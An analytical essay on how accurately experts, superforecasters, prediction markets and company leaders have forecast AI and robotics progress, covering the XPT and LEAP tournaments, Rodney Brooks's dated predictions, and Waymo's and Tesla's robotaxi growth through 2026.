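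Questions with nearly identical titles can also get different forecasts. On the prediction market Manifold, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* stood at 49% in December 2025 for a deadline of 2030, compared with the 30% implied on Metaculus two months earlier. Manifold's question counts a robot from anywhere in the world, even if it is not on sale. The difference between the forecasts could come from the criteria, the forecasters or two months of news. It is about as large as many of the gaps between experts and superforecasters, and neither site chose its forecasters for expertise in robots.

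### General AI, with and without robots

Metaculus has two well-known questions about artificial general intelligence, and only one of them requires robotic abilities. In mid-2026, Metaculus gave these dates:

| | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | About 1,800 |
| General AI, including robotics | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 |

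The difference of three years and two months isn't a clean measure of how far robots lag behind software, because the definitions also differ in other ways.

An early version of the weaker question appears in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which did not yet have "weakly" in its title. One system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation;
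- score at least 90% on a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam;
- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

It also has to be "unified" enough to explain its own answers. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers counts.

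The stronger question has a harder Turing test, in which the judge tries to expose the machine. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the question also requires expertise in many fields, success on difficult intelligence tests, and robotic skill such as assembling a car from instructions. The car is a scale model, so the robotic condition is a demonstration, the easiest of the five kinds of milestone, and a robot could meet it without being useful in a kitchen.

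Adding conditions to a question makes the median date later even when no single condition is slow. Suppose forecasters see an even chance that software will pass all the other tests by the end of 2029 and, independently, an even chance that a robot will assemble the model by then. The chance of both is 25%, so the median date for meeting both is after 2029. A consistent forecaster whose median for the stronger question is November 2030 must therefore expect the robotic skill by then, and possibly much earlier.

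Changes in the forecast over time also suggest that robots were not the main influence on it. The Decoder reports that the median for the stronger question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year to early 2023. AI researchers' predicted dates for robots that fold laundry and build LEGO sets moved by less than a year between 2022 and 2023. Forecasters on Metaculus were probably reacting to language models and assuming that progress in robotics would follow.

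The forecasts for the two questions have since moved closer together. An earlier snapshot in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, taken when about 1,500 people had answered, gives October 2027 for the weaker question and July 2032 for the stronger. That gap of four years and nine months is about a year and a half wider than the gap in mid-2026. Nearly all of the change came from the stronger question. The forecast for the weaker one may have changed little for reasons unrelated to ability. A chatbot can fail a Turing test by refusing a request that any person would grant, and a company has little reason to train its best model on an old video game.

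80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the stronger definition is too strict for someone who cares about office work or scientific research, because it requires robotics, which lags behind. The article also considers it too loose, because an AI that can't carry out long projects or have original scientific ideas could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

LEAP's 2026 question shows how much the rest of a definition can matter. It leaves out physical work altogether, yet its dates are far later: 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half of the panel also has to agree that this has happened. A single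 occupation in which AI falls short would be enough to delay the date. (A footnote to the institute's summary describes a different standard, beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

Part of that 20-year difference comes from who answered. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the question attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. The best way to separate this effect from the effect of the wording is to give different groups the same definition. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked experts and superforecasters the same questions in 2022 and, according to 80,000 Hours, used the stronger Metaculus definition. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives dates of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

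Superforecasters gave a date 14 years later than experts did when the definition included robots, and three years earlier when it didn't. This is consistent with superforecasters being especially doubtful about robots, but the reversal could also have come entirely from superforecasters changing their minds about AI in general, since the two surveys were four years apart, with a boom in AI in between. The panels also consisted of different people. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered the 2022 question, and their ranges overlapped heavily, with superforecasters' answers running from 2035 to 2120 and experts' from 2029 to 2097.

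The wording of a question can shift forecast dates by decades, even within a single survey. AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave a 25% chance that by the early 2030s machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079, according to 80,000 Hours. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Some respondents may have imagined that people would keep certain jobs, such as the priesthood, whatever machines could do. The two dates are more than 40 years apart, a much wider gap than the one between experts and superforecasters on any of LEAP's questions about dates.

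### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Participants in LEAP's first wave predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Critics objected both to the scenarios and to the way the institute reported the answers.

The first objection was that the "slow" scenario assumed too much progress to be called slow. In it, household robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, though they are slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance. Critics pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to be optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Panelists could not choose a scenario in which robots achieve less than this, and the label "slow" may have led them to treat it as the least progress possible.

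The comparison with Metaculus is a little unfair, because a robot that needs guidance and a tidy kitchen is easier to build than a reliable and general one. But the panel's instructions make this difference less clear. An ability counts as achieved only if the AI is about as reliable as a human professional, and it is not obvious how a robot that needs occasional guidance could meet that standard. Panelists are also instructed to consider only what AI can do, not whether anyone uses it, so the scenarios don't cover sales or the share of housework that robots do.

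The design is partly defensible because panelists choose the scenario that best matches their expectations, so one who expects no useful household robots at all can still choose "slow". But "slow" then covers everything from dishwasher robots to no progress, and we can't tell from the answers which a panelist expects.

The second, more serious objection was that the institute had reported predicted shares of a vote as probabilities. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. One critic compared the mistake to reading a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning.

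A little algebra shows how different the two can be. Let $p$ be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and $b$ the share that would choose it anyway if progress were not. The panelist's expected share is

$$pa + (1 - p)b$$

The same answer of 23% is consistent with very different beliefs:

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Implied probability of rapid progress |
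|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 26% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |

Someone who trusts the panel to recognize rapid progress would give an answer close to their own probability of rapid progress, but someone who expects the panel to be split whatever happens could answer 23% while considering rapid progress very unlikely.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report and the announcement, which now describe the figures as shares of panelists. The correction could not fix the answers, however. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted answering with a probability, and others probably did the same, since the description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages. The 23% is therefore an average of probabilities and shares of panelists in unknown proportions.

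Asking about votes at least lets the institute score the forecasts, because no outside record will settle whether progress was "rapid". If most of the panel chooses "rapid", the average expert will have been badly wrong, regardless of which question some experts thought they were answering.

The answers are also somewhat useful for comparing groups. Experts and superforecasters read the same text, so if one group expects a much larger vote for "rapid" than the other, it probably expects faster progress. That inference fails if one group misread the question more often or trusts the panel's judgment less. It also applies only to AI as a whole. A panelist could expect many votes for "rapid" because of software alone, so we can infer almost nothing from the answers about when either group expects a robot to load a dishwasher.

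## Which group has scored better on resolved questions

Neither group has a clearly better record. In the most direct comparison so far, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Experts were closer on AI, and superforecasters were closer on the climate technologies. The comparison did not cover robots.

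### The older evidence

In the 1980s, eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. This made the psychologist Philip Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant, and he became interested in experts' predictions (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about two decades, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's defense spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

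Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the average expert did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same chance. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts. Experts were hardly more accurate in their own specialty than outside it.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, similarly concludes from the research literature that specialists are often poor forecasters even in their own field. It adds that superforecasters' skill in one field does not necessarily carry over to another. This is a problem for relying on their forecasts about robots, since most of them earned the title on geopolitical questions.

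Specialists have done better than generalists on some long-range questions. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Expertise may have helped because a weapons program takes years and involves technical steps that specialists can follow. It could also help with robots, because an engineer can see how far hands and batteries still have to improve.

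But the specialists' lead depended on a few events. Rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 increased it, and rescoring them as if there had been a nuclear war eliminated it.

Superforecasters became known through the ACE tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. University teams competed to produce the best forecasts from large groups of volunteers. The winning team, led by Tetlock and Mellers, put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers into elite groups each year. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that in tournaments of this kind, superforecasters' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for ordinary forecasters' combined forecasts. The superforecasters' error was therefore about 25% smaller.

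This comparison is between two sets of volunteers, so it can't show whether superforecasters beat specialists. The popular claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30% is based on comparing a carefully weighted average of the volunteers' forecasts with prices on a prediction market for analysts. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the organizers combined the forecasts.

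The questions were also clear and short-term. A typical one was whether a country would enter a recession within a year. By contrast, panelists who forecast the driverless share of ride-hailing trips for 2030 were predicting more than five years ahead.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT, the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, is a better test, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. It ran from June to October and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Finally, each group of superforecasters joined a group of experts to debate again and submit new forecasts. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and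 2030.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion between experts and superforecasters did not materially change either group's views on threats to humanity. Unfamiliarity with the experts' arguments therefore does not fully explain why superforecasters gave lower estimates of the danger from AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute measured each group's accuracy in standard deviations, which compare the gap between two scores with the usual spread of scores.

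Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A gain of that size would move a forecaster from the middle of the rankings to about the 57th percentile. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

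The result doesn't prove that the two groups are equally good, because 38 questions can reveal only a large gap. Suppose the difference between the groups' Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the questions were unrelated, the average difference would have to reach about 0.06 to stand out from luck. But a single development can affect many related questions. If the differences on any two questions have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only

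$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

unrelated ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 38 questions are worth about eight, and the gap would have to reach 0.14. The gap between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters in the earlier tournaments was only about 0.05, so the XPT could easily have missed one that size.

Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed badly on AI, so its success came from the mix of questions.

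Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That improvement was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The median still did not beat extrapolating the current trend.

### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

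The groups scored similarly overall but very differently on AI. Four of the resolved questions were about tests of AI's abilities. Three involved the tests MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

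| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Experts did better on every question, but their forecasts were still poor. Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and experts 0.58, when answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. (That is a slightly harsh standard, because someone considering many possible test scores can't give each of them 50%.)

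Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology when they forecast the cost of "green" hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity) and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air.

| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air per year | 320,000 tons | 600,000 tons | 10,000 tons |

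Both groups were far too optimistic, and experts were more so. The experts' forecast for the price of hydrogen was less than half the actual price, and their forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high. The superforecasters' carbon capture forecast was 32 times too high.

Experts therefore expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This fits the idea that specialists tend to be optimistic about technology in general. However, AI specialists may have had little influence on the experts' climate forecasts, so the two results don't show that the same people were optimistic about both fields.

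The climate questions are more relevant to robots in one respect, because they concern physical equipment. A company can give millions of users a better language model within days, but somebody has to finance and build every carbon capture machine and every household robot. However, green hydrogen and carbon capture also depend on governments or customers willing to pay extra for lower emissions, whereas a warehouse might buy robots to save money. Two questions are also too few to show that physical technologies generally arrive later than people expect.

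### AI forecasts since 2025

More recent forecasts were also mostly too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Todd, a writer who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. According to Todd, AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Advances these leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

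Several of Todd's examples come from LEAP. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Forecast | What the panel expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Group averages below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
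| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

Only the first of these forecasts has reached its date. The next two have already proved too low, assuming the best score counts. Forecasts that were too high can't be proved wrong until their deadlines, so this early count may exaggerate how cautious the forecasters were.

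It is also hard to tell from the forecasts which group is better. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd forecast 23%, well above the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public. All three averages were therefore more than 30 points too low, and they must have differed from each other by less than that. On software tasks, the expert and superforecaster forecasts differed by six minutes. Todd forecast six hours by the end of 2026 and thinks that is on track. If he proves right, both groups will have been wrong by about two and a half hours.

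Superforecasters may score better on the question of when AI will be able to do eight-hour tasks. They told the Forecasting Research Institute to expect this in 2028, while experts said 2030. If AI reaches that level in 2027, superforecasters will have been closer on a question about AI software, a subject on which they did badly in the XPT.

AI researchers and Todd both seem to have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054, but that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

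That result will not separate LEAP's two groups either, because both gave about a 20% chance for 2030. If LEAP requires recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, a proof from September 2026 can't count before late 2028 because of the two-year wait that Mayland pointed out. Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 could then earn an excellent score even if the proof is correct.

Todd also mentions that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or GDP. AI's abilities and its economic effects can progress at very different rates, which matters for anyone forecasting both what robots can do and how much work they will take over.

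Short-term forecasts of AI have sometimes been quite accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a separate survey that asked people to predict AI test scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. The median for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. Forecasters were about right on a test of AI research skills and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking.

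The FrontierMath result also shows that forecasts depend heavily on whom a survey asks. In the survey that Epoch AI examined, the median respondent expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd's LEAP forecast was 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel expected a lower score than Todd did. Respondents to a survey on AI benchmarks may have followed those benchmarks more closely than LEAP's economists, policy researchers and superforecasters did.

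Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts that were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, and Todd's forecasts were often midway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters could make the same mistake about driverless taxis, because a share that doubles every year gains less than one percentage point in its first year and many points a few years later.

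### Why optimists score well when progress is fast

Three invented forecasters show why a good score in one period is weak evidence of good judgment. Faye gives every AI milestone an 80% chance of arriving on time, Saul gives every one 20%, and Gwen gives every one 50%. In a fast period 80% of the milestones arrive on time, and in a slow period only 20% do. Their average Brier scores would be:

| | Fast period | Slow period | Average of both |
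|---|---|---|---|
| Faye (always 80%) | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Saul (always 20%) | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Gwen (always 50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If fast and slow periods are equally likely and nobody can tell in advance which is coming, Gwen is the best forecaster. But in a fast period, Faye gets the best score by far. Asking her another hundred questions about that period would only make her look better, because their outcomes would share the same cause. Her bias would show up in her scores only if she also forecast through a slow period.

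The XPT's four AI questions have this problem. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 500 using the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters'. The results would favor the experts by a factor of about 65. But rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four outcomes. If that improvement was in effect a single event, the four questions provide little more evidence than one, and the results favor the experts by a factor of only two to four, depending on the question. The true figure is probably in between.

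A forecaster with good judgment should also be able to tell which milestones will arrive sooner than others. The XPT's two groups ranked the four milestones similarly. Both considered the QuALITY result the most likely and the Olympiad medal the least likely, and they disagreed only slightly about the order of the other two. The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters', but general optimism about AI could explain that difference.

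The optimism may still have come from knowledge. In 2022, AI researchers could see that larger models trained on more data kept improving, and someone who understood why had good reason to expect that to continue. Faye could be right for the same reason, if she knew a fast period was coming. Results from one fast period aren't enough to distinguish a forecaster who foresaw it from one who would have made the same forecasts anyway.

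The leaders of AI companies, the most accurate group in Todd's review, have the same problem because they have commercial reasons to predict fast progress in any period. Their success since early 2025 is some evidence that they know things others don't, but much weaker evidence that they would have noticed if progress were about to slow.

### What the scores mean for robots

Experts' better record on AI benchmarks is some reason to expect robots to improve faster than superforecasters predict, if robots' abilities depend mainly on the kind of AI that improved so quickly after 2022. A robot foundation model is partly a language and image model, so some of that progress should carry over. But experts gave better forecasts than superforecasters about language models at a time when developers had plenty of text to train them on. If robots lack training data, as Goldberg argues, the experts' advantage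 on AI benchmarks is a poor guide to who is right about dishwashers.

The experts may also lack the relevant knowledge. A computer scientist who works with language models has seen firsthand how quickly they improve, which is more useful for predicting a test score than the price of a gearbox. AI researchers' record also varies widely. Asterisk judges that the 352 researchers who answered a 2016 survey were about right overall on 32 milestones, though their date for laundry folding was too early. The researchers who answered in December 2024 seem to have been almost 30 years too late on mathematics.

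The climate results provide a little support for superforecasters on questions of production and use. The driverless share of ride-hailing trips depends on factories, capital and permits as well as AI. Superforecasters' median forecast for 2030 was 8%, compared with 20% for experts. The errors on hydrogen and carbon capture are only a weak reason to take the lower figure seriously, because driverless taxi services already have paying customers and have been growing quickly.

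Superforecasters' past errors about AI may also be a poor guide to their current ones. They made the XPT forecasts before ChatGPT came out, and by spring 2026 they were bolder than experts about eight-hour software tasks. Moving superforecasters' robot dates earlier to correct for their 2022 errors could mean correcting for a bias they no longer have.

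## How past predictions about robots and self-driving cars turned out

The tournaments that scored experts and superforecasters had no resolved questions about robots. The best substitute is the record of people and companies that put dates on their predictions. Few gave probabilities, so there are no Brier scores to compare, but it is usually clear whether a prediction was too early or too late. Company leaders who promised driverless cars by about 2020 were much too early, though some of the sceptics' predictions have since turned out to be too late.

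### Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to grade them every New Year until 2050. The list covers self-driving and electric cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) argues for caution in general because people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after the first successful demonstration.

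Each prediction carries one or more labels:

- "NET 2028" (no earlier than) means that the event will not happen before 2028.
- "BY 2028" means that it will have happened by then.
- "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means that it will not happen before 2050, when Brooks will be about to turn 95 or will just have done so.

In the 2022 scorecard, Brooks marked predictions green if they were correct, red if they were provably too pessimistic and blue if they were too optimistic. In 2025 he added a grade called "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened early but not in the form that companies had promised.

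The table gives some of the results, which come from Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and the July update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). The number of Waymo cities comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
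| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo had a service much like this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| A major city closes a sizable area to human drivers | NET 2027, BY 2031 | No city is close |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
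| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | NET 2026 | None |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | NET 2025 | None |
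| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Slow progress, except with suction grippers |

Brooks thinks his predictions held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. For example, he had hoped governments would fund research on robots for elderly care, and had expected conversational AI with a long memory by 2025.

He also lists things he missed. He predicted that something big would happen in AI but had no idea that it would be language models, and he calls the 2023 date lucky. He did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. He nearly predicted that Bitcoin, then worth about $13,000, would fall to $200, but left that out because he knew nothing about how cryptocurrencies are priced.

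### Knowledge or caution?

Most of Brooks's predictions were hard to get wrong, so his grades are less impressive than they look. A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction fails only if the event happens before the stated date, so it stays right even if the event never happens. Of his 18 predictions about cars, 17 only rule out an early arrival, and the other gives a latest date.

A forecaster who knew nothing about robots and wrote "not before 2030" next to every item in the table would do as well as Brooks on the fifty cities, the ban on human drivers, electric cars, elderly care and package delivery. Predictions in this format are easy to get right because they fail only if the event happens before the given date. Brooks's electric car prediction counts as correct even though he now considers it wildly optimistic.

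Nora would do worse than Brooks on the next big thing in AI. Brooks gave it a window of only a few years, and something very big did arrive in that time. But he predicted something "beyond deep learning", and he describes language models as larger networks built from the same parts. On a literal reading, the event he predicted has not happened yet.

The San Francisco taxi service is the most awkward result for Brooks. He did not expect such a service before 2032, and it arrived about eight years earlier, so under the 2022 rules it should be red. He objects that people in 2018 were promising cars that needed no human help, whereas Waymo's cars can get guidance from remote staff. He also complains that the cars often drop him some way from his house.

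The objection about remote staff has some merit. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars are designed to treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

But Brooks has not applied this standard consistently. In July 2026 he relaxed his definition for the fifty-city prediction to include services with remote helpers. This didn't put the prediction at risk, because Waymo was still far short of fifty cities. If the same definition applied to the San Francisco service, his prediction about that service would be a clear miss.

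He also underestimated Waymo over a much shorter period. In July he expected it to reach ten cities by the end of 2026, so it would have had to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. It had reached 15 by early November, so it now has to grow a little more than threefold. He will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

Brooks's predictions about robots don't seem to have held up better than his predictions about rockets, which suggests that knowledge of robots wasn't the main reason for his success. In both fields, progress was mostly slower than even he expected. For example, he expected space companies to fly tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in that business have paused their flights.

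Brooks's skill may therefore lie in knowing how slowly new hardware of any kind spreads. He writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Much like superforecasters, Brooks reasons from base rates such as these, but he takes his reference classes from a career building robots. We can't tell from his record whether the method or the career matters more.

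Base rates of this kind can also lead forecasters to predict too little growth. Brooks calculates that the total number of Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year, and calls that very high for a complex technology. Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, or about 250% a year. A forecaster who had treated 38% as close to the limit would have been badly wrong about Waymo, although growing quickly is easier from a small base.

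Brooks's specialist knowledge is clearest in his reasons for doubting humanoids. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power in an emergency, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone. The danger also rises steeply with weight, so manufacturers are making lighter robots, which are too weak to hold up an elderly person. An outsider probably wouldn't think of either problem, and engineers can check whether anyone has solved them.

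Brooks's newest prediction about humanoids will be much harder to check. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, but he gives no test for "pathetic". He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since his company Robust.AI makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories, where humanoid makers hope to sell theirs.

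### What company leaders promised

People building self-driving cars were far more optimistic. In a 2015 TED talk, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure that his eldest son, who would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, wouldn't need a license. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021. It closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without having put such cars into service. Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

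Brooks has kept a list of 20 such predictions by major executives, collected in 2017. Eighteen had deadlines in 2025 or earlier. None came true on time, and by Brooks's account none had come true by January 2026 either.

The list makes these failures seem more informative than they are. Bold promises attract attention, so a list of well-known predictions probably leaves out the cautious ones. Self-driving also turned out to be much harder than almost everyone in the industry had thought. The 18 misses share that cause, so they are closer to one large mistake than to 18 separate ones. The executives were also trying to attract investors, customers and engineers, and some may have privately expected later dates than they gave.

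Tesla's more recent targets follow the same pattern. The company began a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year. In November he said it would double, which would make about 60. He had also named six more cities for 2025, but according to Brooks the service reached none of them.

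Waymo has a much better record of keeping its promises. It said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and did. It then promised five more US cities for 2026 and had added ten by November. Executives at both companies have a financial interest in optimism, so a company's record of meeting deadlines is a better guide to its future promises than the general rule that executives exaggerate.

However, some of Waymo's announcements are easy to misread. Waymo (2026) announced in February that it was "laying the groundwork" for service in more than 20 additional cities that year, including Tokyo and London. Someone skimming the announcement could think Waymo had promised to carry passengers in all of those cities in 2026.

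### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

In January 2024, sceptics of self-driving cars seemed to have been right. Cruise, a General Motors company and Waymo's main rival at the time, had stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics of robotaxis as "ultimately validated" and quoted a warning from Brooks that another AI winter might be close.

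Waymo's growth since then has overtaken that verdict:

| | Paid rides per week | Vehicles | US markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 50,000 | | A few |
| Spring 2025 | 250,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| Spring 2026 | 500,000 | 3,791 | 10 |
| November 2026 | No new figure | 4,488 | 15 |

The ride figures come from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report, and from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Brooks gives the fleet size for 2025. Waymo doesn't regularly publish its fleet size, so the two figures for 2026 come from safety recalls. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, counted 3,791 Waymo driving systems in a recall reported on May 1. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a November recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

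Waymo's fleet grew about 2.5-fold in the year to May 2026 but only 18% in the next six and a half months, or about 36% a year. The comparison is rough because the May recall may not have covered every vehicle, and growth could pick up again as Waymo introduces a new model. But a forecaster who looks only at the doubling of rides up to March would miss the slowdown.

It is unclear whether Waymo will meet its most ambitious recent target. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) says that the company was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. The latest official figure is 500,000, from March. Spread over the 3,791 vehicles in the May recall, that is about 19 rides per car per day. At that rate, 4,488 cars would provide about 590,000 rides a week. Liberal.gr's lower estimate of about 3,000 cars in early 2026 implies 24 rides per car per day, or about 750,000 a week with 4,488 cars.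 Reaching a million with that many cars would take about 32 rides per car per day. The headline of Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, suggests the equivalent of about 920,000 a week, but it is phrased as a question, so the figure is tentative. Even a million a week would be only about 1% of US ride-hailing trips.

Waymo's cars seem to be much safer than human drivers. Waymo (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, or about 185 instead of roughly 1,030. The analysis is the company's own and covers five metropolitan areas. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, but the fleet was growing and most of the crashes were minor. Waymo also reports that its crash rate per mile has fallen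 every year since 2023.

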